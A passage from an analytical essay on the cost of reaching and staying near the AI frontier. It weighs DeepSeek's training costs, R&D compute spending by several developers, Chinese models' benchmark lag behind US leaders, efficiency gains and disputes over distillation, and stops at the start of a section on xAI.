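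The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported for the whole run. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price for computing.

DeepSeek stated that the total left out earlier research and the experiments behind the design. V3 relied on two designs that DeepSeek had already tested in its predecessor, V2, and it learned some of its reasoning from one of the company's R1 models. The $10,000 for post-training can't include the cost of making that R1 model. The total also left out salaries. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the cost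 of developing four well-known models, among them GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Energy made up 2% to 6%.

A rental price also doesn't show what the hardware costs to buy. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. Buying that hardware cost about $800 million. A newcomer can avoid the purchase only if a cloud company has already bought the hardware and will rent out thousands of chips for a few months.

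For DeepSeek, the difficulty was getting the chips at all. "Money has never been the problem for us", its chief executive said in a remark that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes, blaming bans on shipments of advanced chips instead. The formula can't price chips that a developer isn't allowed to buy. (By the time it took outside investment in June 2026, money mattered as well.)

The $5.6 million figure may be close to what it would cost to repeat V3 using the methods DeepSeek published, but it is much too low for a team that had to discover those methods first.

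### The rest of the research bill

Epoch AI had already estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs of models it released. One company's spending in one year might have been unusual, so Denain and Wu compared it with the R&D compute spending in MiniMax's and Z.ai's prospectuses.

They compared each company's spending over four quarters with the cost of the final training runs for models it released in a window starting one quarter later, because developers pay for a model's research some months before releasing it. They took the FLOP for each run from Epoch AI's database and converted them into dollars with the formula above. To test how much their guesses mattered, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP counts.

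| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The error bars are wide. The cost of a FLOP differs nearly fivefold between the low and high ends of the assumed ranges, which is also why the estimates for V4-Pro run from $12 million to $54 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost a median estimate of $18 million (90% interval, $5 million to $51 million). Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% interval, 6.4% to 23.5%). That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the research behind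 them.

Two other problems skew the estimates in opposite directions. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. Z.ai's $216 million covers only the computing it bought from other companies, so if it also did research on its own machines, the true share for final runs is below 12.3%.

Only an implausible combination of errors would put the final training run above half of R&D compute spending at any of the three companies. Cottier and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the total compute behind a model was between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run, relying mostly on evidence from GPT-3 and other models of 2020 to 2022. The newer figures imply 4 to 10 times. The gap is partly a matter of definition, since Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on R&D compute, including research that may never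 lead to a product. It probably also reflects a real change, as developers now generate much more synthetic data and have more ideas to test.

If DeepSeek divides its spending as the other three did, V4-Pro's $22 million run would be part of a programme costing roughly $100 million to $230 million in compute. DeepSeek has never published a total.

The split also matters for the disagreement over fast-following. If followers can learn from the leaders which ideas work, they should spend less on experiments and a larger share on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits this prediction. Z.ai doesn't, because its share for final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu conclude that three data points can't settle the matter. That seems right, especially since excluding a video generator changes one of the three by ten percentage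 points.

### The rising price of staying level

The standard account of how fast training costs were growing comes from Cottier and colleagues (2024), who studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. They found that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive run they found was GPT-4's, at $40 million. If the trend continued, a run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027.

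Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the billion-dollar run sooner, in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on all the final runs for its released models combined. The leaders don't publish the cost of individual runs, so it is hard to say whether the 2.4-fold trend has continued. Other spending associated with the runs has certainly reached billions of dollars.

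Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth at about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

A newcomer wouldn't have to match all of this, because much of it pays for inference, which brings in revenue. Epoch AI calculates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. If the split was still 60:40 in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6 billion on R&D compute that quarter, more than OpenAI did in all of 2024. R&D's share may well have shrunk since 2025, because Anthropic's sales have grown so quickly.

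Revenue growth has made Anthropic's compute costs easier to bear. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose by 382% over the same period, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). These figures imply that compute fell from around 150% of revenue to around 60%. The entrants with published accounts have spent several times their revenue on compute. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent about $180 million on compute, including inference, and took in $53 million. Z.ai's compute bill for the first half of that year was about seven times its revenue.

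*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which makes better AI. This is a version of the race that Sutton described, in which a growing market raises the spending needed to compete for it. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of about $105 billion. Every other company that mainly develops models, including Mistral and the Chinese startups, was below $1 billion in the paper's latest figures, some of which dated from late 2025. A company of that size can't pay for research on a leader's scale out of sales, so it depends on investors.

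A new developer may also pay more for each chip-hour. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of compute bought at short notice; the other cause was a $2 billion charge for matching donations. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to the company's amended share prospectus, such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic has responded by signing long contracts. Its commitments come to about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due by the end of September 2027 and the last payments in 2045.

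The difference in price matters for Baumol's theory, which applies only if newcomers can leave without losing their money. A startup that rents by the month can leave easily but pays the high price. To get the low price, it has to commit to years of payments, which it will owe whether or not its models succeed. Few suppliers would accept that commitment from a company with no revenue unless somebody richer guaranteed the payments.

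A leader can use up much less capital than it spends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. By his calculation, the company reached the frontier and stayed there for years using about $10 billion of its investors' money, while customers paid for most of its other spending. This is only partly encouraging for entrants, because Anthropic did most of its catching up when it spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on compute, and a company that starts now has to catch up with one that spends $40 billion.

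Lenders have also been willing to rely on future revenue, at least for a leader. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's sales rose sharply in 2026. A single one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, so an entrant that wants its own will need equally patient lenders, and it may not have the billions of dollars in sales that Anthropic could show them.

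### Matching last year's frontier, and matching today's

While the leaders' spending has grown, the cost of reproducing a given model has fallen quickly. Cottier and colleagues found that their estimates of training costs roughly doubled when they used cloud rental prices. On that basis, GPT-4's final training run would have cost about $80 million in early 2023. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek's V3 cost $5.6 million on a similar basis, and DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as GPT-4o, GPT-4's successor.

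*Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier and performed about as well or slightly worse. Training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours and training V3 took 2.788 million, an elevenfold difference. Nearly all of the difference arises because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses 37 billion. Most of the reduction therefore came from a single design change, which a developer can't make twice.

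Later savings in computing have been smaller. V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two V4 models, has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens. Its training took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter less than V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4-Flash beat the base version of V3.2, an updated V3, on 17 of 24 benchmarks but did worse on some of the mathematics and coding ones.

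It is therefore getting cheaper for an entrant to match a model from last year, but a model that was near the frontier then isn't near it now. Staying the same distance behind the leaders is getting more expensive.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a final run, and a follower can match last year's best model for 8% of that, the share from the earlier fast-following calculation. The follower pays $80 million. If the leader's spending triples every year, its run three years later costs $27 billion. A follower that is still one year behind then pays 8% of that, about $2.2 billion, which is 27 times the original $80 million.

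If the follower's budget stayed at $80 million instead, its models would keep improving because each dollar would buy more capability every year, but it would fall from one year behind to about two years and four months behind. Both sides could therefore cite the company as proof.

These numbers rely on the same simplifications as the earlier calculation, and they assume that methods and chips improve at a steady rate. But the difference between the two prices doesn't depend on the exact rates. As long as the leaders' spending grows, followers have to spend more to stay a fixed distance behind, however efficient they are.

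DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. If that is accurate, the final training run for a near-frontier model cost about $22 million in 2026. OpenAI's $50 billion should be compared with DeepSeek's total spending on compute, which isn't public, rather than with the cost of one run.

### What data would settle it

The most useful figure would be the total R&D compute, over several years, of developers at a known distance behind the frontier. Final training runs are too small a share of the cost to substitute for this figure, and company totals mix research with inference. Denain and Wu say the main obstacle to such work is a lack of reliable data on compute spending, and their best source has been company share listings.

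Company disclosures are improving for the leaders but are less good for the entrants. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, and an amendment a week later added unaudited third-quarter accounts. DeepSeek published the chip-hours for V3 but no equivalent figure for V4. Even listed companies' spending is hard to establish. One of Epoch AI's analyses puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $141 million for the four quarters to September 2025, while another puts it at $142 million, even though it covers only the last three of those quarters.

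Researchers would also need to know what entrants and leaders pay for the same chips, and their cancellation terms. Without this information, nobody can tell how much of the money is recoverable. The budgets of teams that tried and gave up would also help, but failed startups rarely publish their accounts.

The plausible costs of staying six months behind the frontier vary enough to change the conclusion. At $500 million a year in R&D compute, Mistral's latest €3 billion would last more than five years. At $5 billion a year, the $7 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised would last less than eighteen months.

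## Whether efficiency can replace compute: DeepSeek and other Chinese developers

MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than a tenth as much on compute in 2025 as Anthropic did, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more than Anthropic. DeepSeek and Moonshot don't publish comparable totals, but Epoch AI estimates that their training runs are around a tenth the size of those for leading American models. Despite this gap, all four have kept releasing models that resemble the best American ones of a few months earlier, so they are the natural place to look for evidence that better methods can replace compute.

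### From R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, and R1 followed in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, four months earlier, and the full o1 in December. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25. The figure for o1 is speculative, because Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added little further training. If that figure is right, DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's best public model with about a tenth of the training compute.

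The size of the gap depends on the measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150. R1 scored 139.3, between o1-mini at 136.6 and o1 at 142.7. The table covers the Chinese entrants from R1 onward, using Epoch AI data up to May 2026.

| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | A leading US model at the time | Gap in points |
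|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139 | o1 | 3 |
| R1 (updated) | DeepSeek | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 | o3 | 5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | GPT-5 | 4 |
| V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | February 2026 | No estimate | 147 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 9 |
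| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | No estimate | 150 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | April 2026 | No estimate | 152 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 6 |

Epoch AI refits the scale as new results come in, which can move an older model's score by a point or two, so small differences between rows mean little.

The efficiency gains are large. Training Kimi K2.5 took about a quarter of the compute OpenAI used for the original GPT-4 in 2023, and it scored 22 points higher. Some of that improvement comes from reasoning, which uses more compute each time the model answers and isn't counted in the training figure. But the American models improved at least as fast over the period in the table, and no Chinese model listed there came closer to the leaders than R1 had.

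DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. By the earlier calculation, V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times as much as R1. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. K3 made the strongest first impression of any Chinese model since R1. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported that K3 scored 57 on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot released an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October.

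### How many months behind

Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the top of its index since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI also measures the lag between open-weight and closed models, which is nearly the same comparison because so many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. Epoch AI's October 2025 analysis had put it at three months and 7 points. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says the gap for open models narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. The gap seems to have narrowed up to 2025 and stayed roughly the same since.

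These figures depend on how one measures the lag. Developers release models every few months, so a follower rarely matches the score of an older frontier model exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that one can measure from the frontier model scoring just above the follower, from the one scoring just below it, or between trend lines drawn through each group. scaling01 prefers the trend lines.

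Estimates of how far Kimi K2.6 trailed the leading models depend a good deal on the comparison used. In April 2026 it beat GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old, and lost to Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months old. The top score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, K2.6's 6-point gap to GPT-5.4 Pro represented about five months of progress. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the same calculation gave a lag of six and a half months.

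The lag in months can also stay the same while the gap in ability grows. A four-month lag is a gap of about 4.7 points if the frontier gains 14 points a year, and about 9.3 points if it gains 28.

V4-Pro is the Chinese model with the most independent testing, but estimates of how far it trails the leading models differ. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-V4*, estimates three to six months, based on standard reasoning benchmarks where V4-Pro scored just below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. ChinaTalk thought that "it feels further". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated about eight months from its own tests, which makes V4-Pro comparable to GPT-5.

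CAISI used a method from school exams. It assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to five subject areas. It then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On any given task, then, GPT-5.5 had more than ten times V4-Pro's odds of success.

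CAISI's findings should be treated with some caution because it belongs to a government that wants American developers to stay ahead. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published scores. AISI's findings are broadly compatible with CAISI's. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4-Pro did about as well on 70 short cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In a long simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the frontier for such work.

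On the same tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the simulated attack. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for the open-weight models of early and mid-2025, so the gap in cybersecurity had narrowed. The gap has stayed broadly the same since then. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's October model matched Anthropic's Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI notes that Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model by the time of the comparison.

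### Why followers look better on public benchmarks

In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4-Pro looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, though DeepSeek claimed less in its text than these results suggested. The individual scores CAISI published show where the other six months of V4-Pro's lag come from.

| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
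| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

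V4-Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five mathematics and science tests, all of which use published questions. It trailed by 16 and 17 percentage points on the two tests that developers can't easily see in advance.

Developers may tune their models to well-known benchmarks, or train on text that happens to contain the answers. But much of the same pattern could appear without any tuning, because a mathematics contest can't distinguish between good models once they all score above 90%. The private tests are also harder, so these results can't show how much of V4-Pro's deficit comes from unfamiliar questions and how much from difficult ones.

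News reports often express the gap as a percentage, which makes this problem worse. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had measured a gap of 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was around 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The gap would shrink like this if the followers were catching up, but also if everyone were approaching the maximum score. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2.6 was 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, but that percentage is meaningless because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

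Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits the same pattern. Despite its results on Arena, its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was "exactly on the Chinese trend line", as Mowshowitz wrote in *On Kimi K3*. He thought that, after allowing for K3's unusually good benchmark scores, its practical performance was about what one would expect from a Kimi model scaled up to 2.8 trillion parameters.

K3's weakest results came in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and recorded how far each got towards exploiting them. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average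 of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

### Inventing better methods

A developer short of compute can try to invent methods that do more with each chip, and DeepSeek has a good record of doing so. V4's main innovation concerns attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. Ordinary attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

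V4 combines two forms of attention that need less computation and memory. In one, the model merges its stored notes on several neighbouring tokens into a single entry, then uses only the entries that seem most relevant. In the other, it merges notes on far more tokens into each entry but uses every entry. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for stored notes, even though it has more active parameters. This makes the model much cheaper to run on long texts, which matters for a company with few chips and many users, but it saves little when training on short ones.

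Moonshot has worked on reducing training costs. A neural network processes text in layers, and each layer normally receives the sum of everything the earlier layers produced. Moonshot instead let each layer vary how much it takes from different groups of earlier layers. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that a model with this change matched an ordinary one with 20% less training compute.

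A 20% saving in compute is valuable, but a developer would need about ten such savings to make up for a tenfold gap (0.8^10 is about 0.11), and its rivals would have to adopt none of them. Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish their methods, so the leaders can use them.

Epoch AI sees some merit in the idea that a shortage of chips makes developers more inventive. A company with little compute has to look for savings, and it can more easily risk an unproven design because a failed run costs it less. The leaders' runs are many times larger, so they have more reason to stick with what works.

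However, the leaders have more compute for testing ideas, and some ideas save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, which helps the leaders most. The leaders also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The difference is still about twofold after adjusting for living costs. OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that new methods probably don't favour developers with less compute and may favour the leaders.

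That seems right for the large advances. The smaller savings may be more evenly spread than Epoch AI's examples suggest, because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish theirs while the leaders keep most of theirs secret. Outsiders will overrate the Chinese developers if they count published innovations, or the Americans if they count famous breakthroughs.

### Copying the leaders' methods

Reproducing an advance is easier than making it, partly because the follower already knows it is possible. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also gives an example from biology. DeepMind revealed in 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, but at first published only an outline of how it worked. Within seven months, a small academic team built a rival, RoseTTAFold. It used about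 half as much compute and scored 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

Copying worked as well as it can in both cases, but neither copy overtook the original. Even if a follower understood a new model on the day of its release, training its own might take three months, and the leader would keep advancing during that time. In practice, followers need time to understand a new model, which helps explain why MiniMax and Z.ai still spend so much on experiments.

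Leading and newer AI developers can all copy each other's methods. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters that outside researchers had published in 2024 and Moonshot had adapted for large models. The leaders read the same papers and have more compute to test what they find. Researchers who move between companies also carry knowledge both ways.

Followers have one advantage in that they can learn more from the leaders' secrets than the leaders can learn from theirs. That advantage would have to be enormous to offset a tenfold difference in compute, and Epoch AI doubts that it is.

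### Training on the leaders' outputs

Distillation is the one method that clearly helps followers more than leaders, because the leader has already paid for the stronger model and the follower pays only for its outputs. (The term originally meant training a small model on a larger one's full set of probabilities for each next word, which outsiders usually can't see.)

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek. When it released R1, it also used about 800,000 examples generated with R1 to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME and MATH, two sets of competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

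| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill well but broad knowledge badly. A model with a fifth of R1's active parameters kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% of R1's score on the other two tests. The smallest model scored 33.8% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four possible answers to each question.

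The 32B model also saves less computation than its size suggests. R1 has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token, so the 32B model uses nearly as much computation per token as its teacher and still scores lower on all three tests.

The evidence for broader abilities is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Other techniques also contributed, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, yet people comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini preferred the full version only 56% of the time. But the mini models often do much worse on tests of factual recall.

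From examples like these, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several-fold, but doubts that the saving reaches tenfold for a model with broad abilities. Distillation also needs little data. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples came to about 4 billion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion used in V4-Pro's main training.

One can check this guess against the observed lag. The growth rates in the earlier fast-following calculation, for the leaders' compute and for better methods, are together worth a 12.3-fold increase in compute every year, so a follower's lag in months is

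12 × ln(compute gap ÷ follower's saving) ÷ ln(12.3)

With a tenfold compute gap and no special saving, the follower should be 11 months behind. If distillation and copying halve the compute it needs, the lag falls to under eight months, and if they cut it to a quarter, to a little over four. Most recent measurements lie between four and eight months, as we would expect from a two- to fourfold saving. The growth rates are rough and partly out of date, and the compute gap isn't exactly tenfold, so this is only a plausibility check. Still, the measured lags are consistent with Epoch AI's guess but not with a saving large enough to cancel the whole gap.

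Distillation has other limits. It works only while the leaders keep offering their best models to outsiders. Epoch AI, citing the researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that distillation also can't fully replace reinforcement learning, which developers need to build reliable reasoning and agents.

### The dispute over distillation

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Epoch AI calculates that 10 million exchanges with Claude, at 10,000 tokens each, would have given MiniMax 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used for its small R1 models. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

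American officials later made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

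Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. The technique is common and isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

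There is little evidence of how much distillation contributed, which matters more for entrenchment than whether it happened. Some researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse, and inferred that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight this deserves. The web contains a lot of chatbot text, so a model can pick up another's phrasing without deliberate distillation.

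K3's poor hacking results look like better evidence of distillation. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 nearly matched the leaders on general benchmarks but fell far behind them at writing exploits. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the tests revealed abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

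The explanation is clever, but others fit too. Writing exploits for a modern browser is very hard, and developers with little compute tend to do worst on the hardest tasks anyway. V4-Pro also fell well behind on abstract puzzles, which Anthropic has no reason to block. In October, only three months after K3's release, AISI found K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 at attacking simulated networks, which is hard to reconcile with the original explanation. Moonshot must have found some way to train that ability, even if not from Claude's public answers. Mowshowitz's judgement that distillation is clearly part of the explanation, but nowhere near all of it, seems the safest.

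### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

The argument so far concerns savings that only followers enjoy. Most efficiency improvements are available to everyone, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why these don't let followers catch up with the leaders.

A model's performance depends on its developer's budget multiplied by how much useful training each dollar buys. Each dollar buys more as chips get cheaper and methods improve. Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this change. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training a system to classify 93% of a standard set of images correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model than before.

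Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a training run and a follower spends $100 million, and each dollar then starts to buy three times as much training. The follower can now do what used to take $300 million, and the leader can do what used to take $3 billion. More companies can afford last year's abilities (the access effect), but the leader can also train a more capable model than before (the performance effect), and the ratio between the two is still ten to one. People who cite DeepSeek as proof that compute no longer matters usually leave out the performance effect.

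Followers can catch up when a task has what Pilz and colleagues describe as a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Once the leader reaches the ceiling, further efficiency gains bring only the followers closer to it. CAISI's mathematics results look much like this, with V4-Pro at 97% and GPT-5.5 at 100%. If every good model can do most customers' work, the leaders' extra compute will earn them little.

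A small advantage can be worth a lot to customers who compete with one another, as in financial trading or a lawsuit. The leaders also have a temporary monopoly whenever more compute produces something new. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, and no open-weight model reached the level of Mythos 5 until K3.1 Pro that autumn.

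Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out several things. It holds budgets constant, although leaders have increased theirs faster than others. It assumes that every developer has the same methods, although leaders may keep some secret. Both simplifications make the followers' position look better than it is. The model also assumes that developers can use only the abilities of models they trained themselves, but distillation lets followers gain abilities from leaders' models. Distillation therefore matters much more to followers than a new attention mechanism that everyone can use.

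### A close second tier

The Chinese developers have entered a second tier unusually close to the first. On independent measures, their best models have stayed roughly four to eight months behind the leaders, and none had reached the top of Epoch AI's index by May 2026. In July, K3 came close enough to the leaders to count as a frontier model for a few weeks under a generous definition, but not under one that gives more weight to private tests and difficult tasks.

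This supports Goldstein and Salib's expectation that followers would stay about six months behind at much lower cost, and Vipra and Korinek's forecast of intense competition behind a few leaders. These second-tier companies still matter because many customers care about price. According to AISI, on tasks that both models could solve reliably, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

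The lag may grow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found no evidence in V4 that the gap was shrinking and suggested it might be widening. Epoch AI considers the gap unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls limit Chinese developers' supply of chips.

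K3 is also weaker evidence for efficiency than V3 or R1. It is much larger than its predecessors, and if the White House's accusation about restricted chips is right, Moonshot had more compute than outsiders assumed.

This conclusion should change if a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute topped an independent set of private tests and still matched the leaders after their next releases. It would be even more striking if such a developer produced the next advance as significant as reasoning models and the leaders had to copy it. A single first place on a public leaderboard shouldn't change the conclusion, given how V4-Pro's scores fell on less familiar tests.

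If the leaders stopped offering their best models to the public, the effect on the Chinese lag would help show how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If the lag grew from six months towards the 11 that the compute gap alone predicts, distillation would account for most of their ability to keep up. If it did not grow, their own methods would deserve more credit than American officials give them.

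## Whether money can buy a place at the frontier: xAI

Unlike DeepSeek and Moonshot, which tried to reach the frontier with few chips, xAI tried to do so by buying a great many very quickly. It is therefore the clearest test of whether capital can make up for a late start. Its models briefly led the rankings in 2025 and came close again in August 2026. By November 2026 it was renting out much of its compute to two rivals, and Elon Musk had told his staff that the company was behind.

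### Two years to the top

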